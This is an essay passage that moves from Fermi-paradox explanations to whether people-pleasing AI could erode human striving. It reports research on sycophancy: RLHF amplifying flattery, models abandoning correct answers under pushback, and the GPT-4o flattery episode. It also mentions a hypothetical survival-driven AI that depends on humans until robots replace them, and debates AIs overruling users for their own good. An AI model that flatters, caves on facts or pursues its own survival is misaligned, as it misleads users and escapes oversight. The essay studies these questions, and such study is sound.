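People in the slower-growing societies need not lose ambition. Haqq-Misra and Baum cite the !Kung San of the Kalahari as a people who are clearly intelligent but not expansive, and they think a sustainable humanity could still colonize space. Their example of collapse, Easter Island, has become less convincing because Moreno-Mayar and colleagues (2024), in *Ancient Rapanui Genomes Reveal Resilience*, found no sign in the DNA of fifteen islanders that the population had crashed before Europeans arrived.

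Waste heat also means that rapid growth has to stop on any one planet. Nearly all the energy a society uses ends up as heat, and according to *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024), exponential growth in energy use could heat a planet dangerously within about 1,000 years. A rough calculation gives a similar timescale. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts and Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, so at 1% growth a year, energy use would equal absorbed sunlight in about 870 years. A society can avoid overheating its planet by levelling off its energy use or by moving it into space, so the limit might encourage expansion.

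Haqq-Misra and Baum are right that exponential growth can't last. At 1% a year, a civilization that began with one star system would need 100 billion of them after about 2,500 years, when even its fastest ships could have travelled only 2,500 light-years. But a civilization could fill the galaxy far more slowly. That takes about 37 doublings, and with a billion years available, each could take 27 million years. At the speed it passed Pluto in 2015, the New Horizons probe would cross the galaxy in around 3.6 billion years, and the galaxy's disc is about 10 billion years old. Slower growth therefore explains the silence only if it means almost no growth, or colonies that stop founding new ones. Haqq-Misra and Baum mention models in which colonization dies out and leaves isolated clusters, but those models depend on a separate reason for colonies to stop.

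Collapse is a similarly weak explanation, because it may not be permanent. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) treats a civilization's history as a series of collapses and recoveries. The civilization's "duty cycle" is the share of its existence in which it is technologically active. If 10,000 civilizations existed but each was active only a fifth of the time, a survey could detect about 2,000 at once. Such pauses make civilizations harder to detect, but a civilization that recovers could still expand later.

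Finding a long-lived civilization spread across a galaxy would refute the sustainability solution, but finding an alien probe in the asteroid belt would not, since a slow-growing society could have sent it. Haqq-Misra and Baum recommend looking for such a probe, and note that one between one and ten metres across could easily have escaped notice.

### Burnout or awakening

Michael Wong and Stuart Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic Burnout and Homeostatic Awakening*, also expect growth to end in a crisis, and they base the argument on research about cities. Bettencourt and colleagues reported in 2007 that a city's wages, patents and crimes grow faster than its population. If $N$ is the population and $Y$ is the city's total output, the relationship is

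$$Y = Y_0 N^{\beta}$$

with $\beta$ often around 1.15. This is superlinear scaling, meaning that $\beta$ is greater than one. When the population doubles, output rises by a factor of about 2.2, so each person produces about 11% more. The usual explanation is that people in larger cities meet more people and exchange more ideas.

Now suppose that the city spends its output on maintaining its residents, at a cost of $R$ each, and on adding new ones, at a cost of $E$ each. Its population then grows according to

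$$\frac{dN}{dt} = \frac{Y_0}{E}N^{\beta} - \frac{R}{E}N$$

If $\beta$ is exactly one, growth is exponential, and the population is finite at every date. If $\beta$ is greater than one and the city is already large enough to grow, the growth rate itself keeps rising, and the equation reaches infinity on a particular date. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. Ignoring maintenance costs, the time until it arrives is

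$$t_c = \frac{E}{(\beta - 1)\,Y_0\,N_0^{\beta-1}}$$

where $N_0$ is the starting population.

No real city reaches infinite size. It runs short of some resource first and collapses, unless an innovation such as steam power changes the constants in the growth equation and starts a new period of growth. Each period starts with a larger city, so the next crisis comes sooner. With $\beta$ at 1.15 and the other constants unchanged, a tenfold increase in starting population shortens the time to the next crisis by about 29%.

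Wong and Bartlett suppose that a planet whose inhabitants are all in contact behaves like one enormous city. Eventually its crises arrive faster than anyone can innovate, which they call asymptotic burnout. A civilization that foresees this has some time to change course and put stability and well-being ahead of growth. They call this a homeostatic awakening, after homeostasis, the way a body keeps conditions such as its temperature steady. They cite the cuts in nuclear arsenals and the ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer as smaller precedents. An awakened civilization no longer aims to expand across space, so it would be hard to detect from a distance. A civilization close to burnout would waste enormous amounts of energy, so Wong and Bartlett think humanity may detect one of those first.

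The weakest part of this argument is the step from cities to planets. In *Constructing Cities, Deconstructing Scaling Laws*, Arcaute and colleagues (2015) drew the boundaries of cities in England and Wales in thousands of different ways and found that most measures grew in simple proportion to population. If so, $\beta$ is about one and there is no singularity. Von Hoerner's population curve is also a warning, because it is the same kind of equation with $\beta$ equal to two. It fitted many centuries of data, then failed within a few decades because millions of couples had fewer children, without a collapse or a collective decision to stop growing.

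It is also unclear why an awakened civilization would stay at home. If it cared about long-term stability, it might want settlements around several stars so that it could survive losing its own.

### Going inward

The futurist John Smart thinks advanced civilizations keep developing after they fall silent. His transcension hypothesis, which he set out in 2002 and expanded in a later essay, is that development leads towards smaller and denser structures. Brains process more information per gram than simpler living things, and computer chips keep doing more work in less space. Smart expects this trend to continue until a civilization lives in something like a black hole. Universe Today describes the civilization as living in the region around a black hole, where it can draw on the hole's energy. Smart calls the destination "inner space", and he writes in the essay's subtitle that sufficiently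 advanced civilizations "invariably leave our universe".

Smart defends the very strong word "invariably" by comparing the process to the development of an embryo, which follows much the same course in every healthy member of a species despite many small accidents. But embryos share a genome that evolution has tested over many generations, and Smart needs a comparable constraint on civilizations that share only the laws of physics. Miniaturization also hasn't reduced demand for resources in the one case anyone can examine. Computer chips have become much more efficient while the computing industry has used more and more electricity. A society could live in a very small space and still send probes out for fuel, as Hanson expects virtual reality addicts to do.

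If the hypothesis is right, Smart expects the radio leakage of young civilizations to stop reliably as each one matures. He also expects fewer planets with signs of life in the inner part of the galaxy's habitable zone, where older civilizations have had time to leave. The prediction about planets would be more informative, because extinction would also explain why signals stopped. However, hazards near the galactic centre might produce the same pattern of planets. A single old civilization that was still expanding would refute the claim that civilizations "invariably" leave.

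The Harvard astronomer Avi Loeb has suggested that a civilization might isolate itself for safety. Its members might still be curious but judge contact too risky. This reasoning requires the outside to be more dangerous than staying in one place, which is plausible if the threat is infection or hostile neighbours, but not if it is an ageing star. Several isolated settlements would also be safer than one. The idea is difficult to refute because a civilization that hides well looks the same as no civilization. However, it can't eliminate its waste heat, so infrared telescopes might still detect a large one.

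### A dull galaxy

Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe*, looks for the least dramatic explanation that physics allows, a principle he calls "radical mundanity". He assumes that technology has a ceiling, so that other civilizations may be well ahead of humanity but have made no further leap comparable to harnessing electricity. He also assumes that the galaxy contains a modest number of civilizations near that ceiling, perhaps 100,000. This figure, which he admits is somewhat arbitrary, is the logarithmic midpoint between one and about ten billion.

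A low ceiling on technology rules out the most visible projects. Under such a ceiling, nobody builds a Dyson sphere, a structure that surrounds a star and captures its energy, because it is impossible or there is no use for so much power. Nobody runs a powerful radio beacon for millions of years, because it would be expensive and might never get an answer. Probes are harder to rule out, since Corbet accepts that travel to the nearest stars may be possible even with current technology and that self-replicating probes would keep the cost down.

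He thinks two things would hold explorers back. One is fear that intelligent machines that copy themselves might turn on their makers, which he compares with present concerns about AI. The other is boredom. After a civilization has met a certain number of others ($N_{ennui}$) and found them all at the same technological level, another encounter isn't worth the risk and the long wait. He compares this to habituation, in which an animal responds less and less to a repeated stimulus.

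Corbet suggests that a society might find its neighbours with radio telescopes, and get bored, before it builds any probes. The timing matters because probes that are already copying themselves won't stop when their makers lose interest. He concedes that this may still be the weakest part of his case. Either there must be enough civilizations close together for boredom to set in, or every one of them must decide against probes for some other reason.

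Corbet's evidence for a ceiling is mixed. He cites research finding that papers and patents have become less disruptive, signs that computer chips are improving more slowly, and the fall in American energy use per person since 1979. But Americans now import many goods they used to make, and world energy use has kept rising. He also said AI seemed far from general intelligence, but the rapid progress of 2026 has made a general slowdown harder to argue for. He can answer that objection, because he expects even runaway AI to change the virtual world far more than the physical one.

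Finding a beacon or a Dyson sphere would disprove Corbet's hypothesis. The hypothesis also suggests that a search might succeed fairly soon. Von Hoerner calculated in 1973 that 40,000 civilizations would be about 500 light-years apart, which implies that 100,000 would be about 370 light-years apart. Corbet reports that the Square Kilometre Array, a radio telescope now under construction, might detect a civilization like ours up to 200 parsecs, or about 650 light-years, away. If other civilizations leak as much radio as Earth does, years of sensitive searching without a detection would count against his estimate. He thinks we might be "slightly disappointed" if we did find one, since it would have little to teach us.

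### Waiting for the universe to cool

In all the explanations so far, civilizations expand less than they could for as long as anyone can foresee. In the aestivation hypothesis, named after the summer equivalent of hibernation, civilizations are only waiting. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) propose it in *That Is Not Dead Which Can Eternal Lie*, where they imagine a civilization that wants to do as much computation as possible over its whole future.

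Erasing one bit of information at temperature $T$ costs at least

$$E_{\min} = k_B T \ln 2$$

where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. This minimum is called Landauer's limit. Space is now at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, and as the universe expands, its temperature will fall towards a floor of around $10^{-30}$ degrees. A fixed store of energy would then pay for about $10^{30}$ times as many erasures. The wait is over a trillion years, but a patient civilization might collect its resources early, leave machines to guard them and go to sleep.

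A civilization that lies dormant to save resources for the far future would be extremely ambitious, so its silence would not be evidence about whether comfort saps effort. But it should leave traces, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying distant galaxies out of reach, which gives it good reason to gather matter now. Astronomers have seen no sign of this.

In the main published objection, a reply in *Foundations of Physics*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) argue that Sandberg and colleagues tacitly assumed that a computer can get rid of its entropy, or disorder, only by releasing heat into the background of space. That would take less energy in a colder universe, but today's universe is full of matter that is far from its maximum entropy, and a computer can transfer its disorder to that matter instead. Each bit of order used up this way lets the computer erase one bit, whatever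 the temperature of space. Waiting doesn't increase the supply of order, so sleeping would not bring the $10^{30}$ advantage that was the reason for it.

### How many of these involve comfort?

Comfort is a direct cause only in von Hoerner's 1961 account of degeneration. Homeostatic awakening comes closest to this, because its civilizations put well-being ahead of growth, but they do so to escape collapse, not because they are satisfied. The remaining explanations could all be true of societies whose members were frightened, bored, short of resources or working extremely hard. Whether the outcomes are bad depends partly on values. The table's last column uses the judgment of each proposal's author where the author gave one. Someone who judges outcomes by lost potential, as Bostrom does, would judge any permanent halt more harshly.

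| Explanation | What happens to ambition | Is comfort the cause? | Would the outcome be bad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degeneration (von Hoerner, 1961) | Lost | Yes | Yes |
| Change of interest (Von Hoerner) | Redirected | No | Depends on the new interest |
| Excessive stabilization (Von Hoerner) | Suppressed, then lost | No, fear of crises | Yes, if irreversible |
| Slower growth (Haqq-Misra and Baum) | Limited by resources | No | No |
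| Collapse or burnout (Haqq-Misra and Baum; Wong and Bartlett) | Blocked | No | Yes |
| Homeostatic awakening (Wong and Bartlett) | Expansion given up by choice | Only in part | No |
| Transcension (Smart) | Redirected inward | No | No |
| Protective isolation (Loeb) | Restrained by danger | No | Unclear; safer, but cut off |
| Radical mundanity (Corbet) | Blocked by physics, then dulled by boredom | No | Mildly disappointing |
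| Aestivation (Sandberg and colleagues) | Postponed | No | No |

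## The case that pleasing AI would weaken human striving

Most explanations for why we have found no sign of alien civilizations don't involve comfort, but the worry about AI depends on it. People with this worry expect AI to learn to please its users, companies to have good reasons for allowing it, and pleased users to gradually give up difficult things. This could happen without anyone intending it or the AI disobeying anyone.

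### How approval turns into flattery

Companies train many chatbots partly on human ratings. A rater compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one. A second program, called a reward model, learns from many such choices to score answers, and its scores guide the chatbot's training. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

The rater has to choose straight away. When someone submits a mediocre short story, praise pleases them immediately, but nobody will know whether honest criticism improved their next story until long after the rating. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) sets out mathematically how training on such ratings can make a model more sycophantic.

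Suppose the chatbot can either praise the story or criticize it, and raters prefer the praise 60% of the time. The usual reward model assumes that this percentage depends only on the difference between the two scores, $r_p$ for praise and $r_c$ for criticism:

$$P(\text{praise preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_p - r_c)}}$$

For the result to be 0.6, the difference must be $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. Training then shifts the chatbot towards the higher score. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that it gave answer $y$ before training, the probability afterwards is, in the ideal case,

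$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

where $\beta$ measures how hard the training pushes. Each unit of $\beta$ multiplies the odds of praise by 1.5. A chatbot that praised weak stories 20% of the time before training would do so 27% of the time with $\beta$ at 1, 65% with $\beta$ at 5, and 94% with $\beta$ at 10. A mild preference among raters has become a nearly fixed habit in the chatbot.

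The example assumes that nothing else affects the score. If another signal scored the honest answer more than 0.41 higher, the same training would reduce flattery. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shifted a similar balance towards flattery.

Shapira and colleagues also tested real reward models. They took factual questions in which the user states a mistaken belief, generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all. For 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger batch increased agreement with the mistake on those questions but reduced it on the rest, so optimizing for approval made the chatbot more truthful on most questions.

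The 60% in the example is close to the rate in real ratings. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers in three public datasets: Anthropic's HH-RLHF, rated by crowdworkers; Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote; and Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries.

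| Dataset | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Share more agreeable, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Much of this agreement was appropriate, because the user was right. But when the user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the preferred answer in Chatbot Arena was the more agreeable one 23 percentage points more often than it was the less agreeable one. The gap was only 3 points in HH-RLHF, and in Community Alignment it was 2 points in the other direction. Chatbot Arena's voters generally judge answers to their own questions, as do users who click a thumbs-up button. Shapira and colleagues suspect that this arrangement produces the most biased ratings, because a person with a misconception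 will tend to like an answer that shares it.

However, human ratings may not be the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. Such models learn first to predict text, then to imitate example answers, and finally to give answers that raters prefer. After the imitation stage, the models already showed at least 92% as much sycophancy as they did after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons. But AI models supplied much of the preference data (GPT-4o rated the answers for one of the three models, Tülu 3), so the study is weak evidence about training on users' clicks.

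*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) may explain why studies disagree about where sycophancy originates. Models trained only to predict text already leaned towards an answer that someone in the prompt had suggested, and a professor's suggestion moved them more than an unreliable person's. These models mostly kept their answer when a user objected to it, but every version with later training gave way more often.

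Replacing human raters with AI judges doesn't necessarily stop a model from agreeing when it shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with scoring instructions that emphasized values such as supportiveness and empathy. It agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than a model trained with instructions that played those values down. However, they had looked for values likely to cause trouble. When they picked values at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

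### Competition for users

Companies could notice all this and correct for it, but competition might discourage them. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and two colleagues describe a "survival of the most addictive" on social media and streaming services. They argue that companies refine the formats that hold people's attention and drop the rest, and that a platform that refuses to use addictive formats loses its audience to one that does. The same could happen to chatbots if people choose between them by how much they enjoy the conversation.

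But competition also rewards accuracy. A business that pays for a coding assistant soon finds out if the assistant approves broken code. The computer scientist Stuart Russell is optimistic for a similar reason, according to the summary of his views in 80,000 Hours' 2020 podcast interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*. He expects people to pay more for an assistant that has learned what they really want, such as one they can trust to arrange their meetings. The pressure to flatter is probably strongest where nobody checks the result, as in companionship, personal advice and opinions about a user's own creative work.

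### Reward without achievement

Someone who writes a novel may wait years for praise and never get any, but a chatbot can praise the first chapter as soon as it is written. This extends Miller's idea of fake fitness, because a video game offers every player the same victories, while a chatbot can admire a person's own work, plans and character. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that hardly anyone has friends with limitless affection and patience, and that AI can readily supply both. Some people already have AI romantic partners or describe chatbots as close friends.

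If enough people got recognition from AI, institutions that give it in return for effort would have less to offer. An orchestra can ask for ten years of practice partly because a place in it brings admiration that players can't easily get elsewhere. A local writing group might lose members first, which would leave fewer authors for the small magazine that finds them there, and eventually for the publishers who read the magazine.

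Praise loses value when everyone gets it, which weakens this argument. Once people know that a chatbot praises every poem, they may not care much that it praises theirs. A more capable AI might avoid this problem by praising selectively, which would feel more sincere.

Essays on online forums describe a bleaker possibility, which one of them calls existential ennui. AI would become better than any human at art, strategy and even friendship, so people would no longer have anything to offer one another. This would discourage them from striving, and they might be miserable. AI could cause this just by being better at everything, even if it never flattered anyone.

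### Work that used to build skill

A student who gets an AI to write her programming exercise finishes sooner and probably learns less, though experiments are needed to show how much less. Firms face the same choice on a larger scale. Junior employees become senior ones by doing simple work, slowly at first, so a firm that gives this work to AI saves money now but has fewer experienced people in ten years.

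The effect can begin before AI can do the job. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals stop paying for training for work they expect AI to take over. Fewer people can then do that work, which makes the switch to AI more likely.

Russell calls the eventual result enfeeblement. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) quotes a passage from his book *Human Compatible* in which people become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines", without the knowledge to maintain their own civilization. Russell told 80,000 Hours that humanity has spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent, or roughly ten years for each person who has ever lived. People made that effort because civilization would otherwise have fallen apart, and he thinks grades, honours and Nobel Prizes exist mostly to encourage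 it. He expects the culture of learning to decay very quickly if machines keep everything running, unless people act to preserve it.

He illustrates this with E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops", in which a machine looks after everyone and people pass the time with online lectures. When the machine breaks down, nobody knows how to repair it.

Russell also argues that curiosity isn't natural, since children who survive in the wild without other people show no interest in physics. This is poor evidence, because those children lack language and teachers. Children in an automated society would have both and might lack only a job to prepare for. It is more plausible that fewer people would finish a medical degree if nobody needed doctors.

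Dependence on AI could also reinforce itself, and decisions to delegate that are each reasonable could together leave people too dependent. Hendrycks and his colleagues expect AI to make society faster and more complicated, until people can manage it only by using more AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that people who delegate financial, career and relationship decisions may lose the ability to recognize bad advice, and therefore to know when to stop delegating.

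The danger for institutions is greatest where mistakes can do serious harm. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger warn that governments and companies with weakened judgment could mishandle hazardous technologies inherited from earlier generations. They recommend tracking people's attention span, literacy, numeracy and working memory to catch any decline early.

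People have given up many skills before, such as weaving cloth and navigating by the stars, without becoming feeble. Most learned to do something else. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the more complex ones, whereas AI may take over the complex ones too. The disagreement is therefore about whether people will still have a practical reason to learn anything difficult. Honesty in AI makes no difference here, since a chatbot that never flatters a student can still do all of the student's exercises.

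### Less disagreement

People often improve their work because someone has told them it isn't good enough. Suppose a manager plans to reorganize her department. A colleague might warn her that two of the teams will quit. If she asks a sycophantic chatbot instead, it tells her the plan is bold, and she leaves it unchanged. If her colleagues have consulted their own chatbots, each arrives at the planning meeting more certain of a different plan.

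Larger institutions depend on disagreement as well. Scientists rely on referees and rivals who want to find their mistakes, and a minister needs officials willing to say that a policy will fail. If an AI adviser that had learned to please the minister replaced those officials, bad policies would probably last longer.

Rousse, a philosopher at Berkeley, thinks that people could also lose the habit of dealing with one another. If AI agents handle everyone's scheduling, messages and negotiations, people get less practice at making requests, keeping promises, repairing misunderstandings and holding each other to account. He regards this as part of a wider loss of the skills needed to care about something, such as noticing that it matters, putting the concern into words and committing to it without any guarantee of success. An AI that removes every uncertainty and picks the best option also removes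 the occasions to practise them. Rousse has no measurements to support this, but his account suggests how people who get everything they ask for might eventually stop wanting anything new.

### Losing influence

Discussions of AI risk often group enfeeblement with loss of control. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses a single category for people who become "cognitively enfeebled" and people who lose the ability to shape their own lives. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with lost influence, which can happen to people who are as capable and ambitious as ever.

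According to this argument, economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well at present partly because of voting and consumer choice, but also because they need human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. A government that lives on taxes from wages has a reason to educate its citizens and listen to them. Governments that live on oil revenue have less reason to, and tend to be less responsive. If AI did most of the work, other governments could also have less reason to educate their citizens and listen to them.

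Competition would make this hard to resist, because companies and states that insisted on keeping humans in charge would fall behind those that didn't. Losses in one area would also spread to others. For example, a company that grew rich by replacing workers could use its profits to lobby against laws that protect workers.

People can be disempowered without being content. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may be richer than before while most economic activity serves purposes unrelated to them. In absolute disempowerment, they may be unable to afford land or energy even though entertainment is cheap. They could campaign, study and work as hard as they liked without changing anything. Conversely, a contented population might keep full control and repeatedly vote to go on relaxing.

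People delegate decisions all the time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts the resulting loss of influence as an existential risk only if people permanently lose any realistic means of changing the arrangement.

The two dangers could reinforce each other, since people without skills would be slower to notice that they were losing control, and once they had lost it they would have less reason to acquire skills. Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About* calls a mixture of both "human domestication" and argues that it is far more plausible than extinction. It compares AI to urban highways, which are hard to remove even where they have damaged neighbourhoods, because too many people depend on them. It also argues that an AI bent on survival would need humans to maintain its servers and cables, but only until robots could do the work.

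### Would aligned AI do this?

Many AI researchers would reply that an AI which leaves its users weak and dependent is not aligned. Russell makes this point himself. He wants machines whose only purpose is to satisfy human preferences, and he believes that in the long run humans prefer not to be enfeebled. A properly designed machine would therefore sometimes refuse to help, as parents eventually stop tying a child's shoelaces. Rousse cites the writer Brian Christian's similar argument that good carers often go against what someone wants now to help them flourish.

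This is a good answer to the prediction in the forum essays that obedient AI will make people comfortable and obsolete. An AI that served people's considered aims would help those who wanted to become good at something, and might be the best teacher they ever had. The essays are right, though, that an AI which granted every momentary wish might do a lot of damage.

The answer is less convincing for people who think it over and choose comfort anyway. An AI that overruled them would impose someone else's idea of a good life, and few adults would buy an AI that refused to do things they could do themselves. AI may also influence what people want. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a video recommender that increases viewing time by pushing users towards more extreme opinions, which makes their next choice easier to predict. Researchers dispute how much real recommenders do this, but a chatbot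 that talked to someone every day would have more opportunity to. If it lowered a person's ambitions gradually enough, the person might sincerely approve of the result.

Aligning each AI with its own user also does not solve problems that arise from many separate choices. A firm that stops hiring trainee engineers gets what it wants, and its customers get lower prices, but if many firms do this, the country may run out of experienced engineers. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent gradual disempowerment, and add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

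### What developers tell their models

Leading developers accept in principle that AI shouldn't undermine its users' aims. In the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues tell Claude not to flatter people or try to make them use it or rely on it more. They want Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is engaging. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, it may provide that support while helping them find other sources.

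OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, has a section against sycophancy. A model should not change its account of the facts to suit the user's opinion, and when a user asks for criticism it should be a "firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise". In October 2025 OpenAI added a section discouraging replies that could isolate users from other people or make them emotionally reliant on the chatbot.

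These rules target empty praise and automatic agreement. They do much less to preserve skill, because both companies want their models to do the work users ask for. Anthropic's exception covers only people who want to improve their own skills.

### GPT-4o as a test

A written rule is not much use if training encourages the behavior it forbids. OpenAI's Model Spec warned against sycophancy in February 2025, two months before the GPT-4o update that the company had to withdraw. OpenAI later admitted that none of its pre-launch checks specifically tested for sycophancy. But many users disliked the flattery and mocked it in public, which counts against the most pessimistic view of users.

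The retirement of GPT-4o is harder to interpret. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but restored it for paying customers within days because so many users protested, some of whom found the new model cold. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that month that some users had asked for the old flattering style back because nobody had ever told them they were doing a good job. OpenAI soon made GPT-5 warmer and said its tests showed no increase in sycophancy. In February 2026, after reporting that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, the company removed it from ChatGPT again despite further protests.

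That percentage is tiny, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, and most of them couldn't choose GPT-4o because they didn't pay. Yang and colleagues describe the protesters as dependent on the model. They also mention lawsuits against OpenAI after cases of harm, including a teenager's suicide. The protests are good evidence that some people become strongly attached to a particular chatbot and that a company will adjust its products in response. But some of the protesters used GPT-4o to write fiction or organize their work, so the protests don't show that these people had stopped striving.

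### Recent measurements of sycophancy

According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), Philippe Laban and colleagues found in 2023 that models changed their answers 46% of the time when asked "are you sure?", averaged over ten models and seven tasks. Newer open models still give way easily. When Yang and colleagues challenged the finished versions of their three models with increasingly forceful objections, the models abandoned correct answers at rates between 43% and 68%. On questions of opinion, they sided with the user more than 90% of the time. Yao and colleagues found that when the user's objection named an alternative answer, most models with later training gave up answers they had been confident about nearly as often as answers they had been unsure of, which looks more like compliance than a response to evidence.

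These percentages need some caution because the models in both studies are much smaller than the ones most people use. Small changes in a test can also greatly affect the results. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* cites research in which models' measured sycophancy changed substantially when the user phrased a claim as a question. It also warns that researchers often rely on automated judges without comparing them with human judgment.

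Bhattacharjee and colleagues did make that comparison. They sent 14 models 3,298 messages designed to tempt an AI into agreeing when it shouldn't, and their judge matched human labels about 92% of the time. Placing a profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Earlier conversation containing personal details also raised it, even if the details were someone else's, while a long stretch of impersonal text lowered it slightly. If chatbots that remember their users behave the same way, they will disagree least with the people who confide in them most.

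## The view that a contented civilization is no disaster

If pleasing AI does everything its critics expect, then in a few centuries people will be safe, happy and no longer attempting anything difficult. Showing that they had lost something would still require an ethical argument. Many people would say that such a life was the purpose of all the earlier effort.

### The case for stopping

A contented civilization might consist of ten billion people on a restored Earth. Nobody goes hungry, the last war ended long ago, and machines do any work people would rather not do. People raise children, cook for their friends, play music and keep gardens. They know their machines could take them to other stars, but they don't want to go. They keep enough technology to deflect asteroids and cure new diseases, and they live like this for half a billion years.

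The main argument for this view is that people have mostly valued effort for its results. Farmers ploughed because they needed to eat, and doctors studied because patients were dying. Once a society has secured food and health for good, the argument goes, there is no reason to demand that it keep struggling.

Someone who calls this future a catastrophe also has to say who suffers from it, since the residents are happy. Their ancestors may have hoped for starships, but it's hard to see why people who have died should decide how the residents spend their time. Settling the galaxy wouldn't improve life for people on Earth, who already have what they want. It might even do harm, since distant colonies could fight one another or mistreat people whom nobody on Earth could help.

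This is a strong defence of a society that doesn't expand, because such a society could still have excellent scientists and composers, but a weaker defence of one in which nobody tries to do anything well. Whether people in the second society are missing something depends on what makes a life good for the person living it.

### What makes a life go well

Hedonists think that only pleasure and pain affect how well a person's life goes. By their standard the contented society is a great success, and it makes no difference whether the pleasure comes from writing a symphony or talking to a flattering chatbot. But a hedonist might object that human beings produce pleasure inefficiently. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), an essay for the research group Forethought, describes a possible future full of "happiness machines" that exist in bliss without meaningful autonomy or growth.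 If conscious experience is all that matters, a planet of contented humans wastes resources that could have supported far more bliss.

On the preference satisfaction view, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) illustrates this with Stoicus, a character created by the philosopher Fred Feldman. Stoicus wants peace and quiet, has no wish for sensory pleasure, and gets what he wants. It seems wrong to say his life is going badly, and a planet of people like him would be a success too. Some theorists, however, count only the desires people would have if they were well informed and thought clearly. For them, whether the planet is a success depends on whether its residents would still choose peace and quiet if they knew what it was like to discover something.

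Perfectionists believe that developing human capacities, such as reason and creativity, is good in itself, even for people who don't enjoy or want it. They judge idleness most harshly, but they have little reason to object if a civilization never settles other stars. They could admire a civilization around a single star with superb cellists and mathematicians much more than a galaxy full of settlers who spent their lives watching films.

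### The experience machine

In the best-known argument against hedonism, *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagined a device that could stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank. You would choose your experiences in advance, perhaps two years' worth at a time, and believe they were real once inside. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in for life, and concluded that something matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside.

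He suggested that we want to do things as well as experience doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and he thought someone who had spent years in a tank would be neither brave nor kind. Finally, he suggested that we want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can build.

These reasons count against Miller's aliens, who settle for simulated rewards, more than against the gardeners, whose friends and gardens are real. Nozick's "result machine", another device in the same passage, is closer to the worry about AI. It produces in the real world whatever result you would have produced yourself, such as a novel or a cure for a disease, but you don't do the work. He found "their living of our lives for us" the most disturbing thing about all these machines.

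In a later version, from 1989, Nozick added that a life of "bovine contentment" would be happy but superficial. He also argued that most of us would prefer a life that grew steadily happier to one that grew less happy, even if the total happiness were equal. This preference need not count against a civilization that has plateaued, because everyone is born without skills and individual lives can still improve as people learn.

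### What people choose, and why

Most philosophers share Nozick's reaction. In a 2020 poll reported in PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 77% of 1,642 respondents said they would not enter his experience machine and 13% said they would. Experiments suggest that answers depend heavily on how the question is worded.

De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed Nozick's choice by asking students to imagine that they had spent their whole lives in a machine and could now leave. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tested Nozick's version and one about a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine, had nearly all his best experiences there, and must now choose permanently between life in the machine and life outside it. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, used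 the Boris scenario but made the two lives equally happy. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, asked people to choose for themselves, and told one group that their family and friends had all entered machines of their own. The percentages for De Brigard's students are as reported by The Chronicle of Higher Education.

| Researcher | Choice | People asked | Favoured reality |
|---|---|---|---|
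| De Brigard | Leave the machine for an undescribed real life | 24 students | 54% |
| De Brigard | Leave it for a maximum-security prison | 24 students | 13% |
| De Brigard | Leave it for life as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 24 students | 50% |
| Weijers, 2013 | Enter Nozick's machine | 79 students | 84% |
| Weijers, 2013 | Boris, much happier in the machine | about 80 students | 45% |
| Rowland | Boris, equally happy either way | 81 people online | 90% |
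| Weijers, 2018 | Enter a machine alone | 140 people online | 58% |
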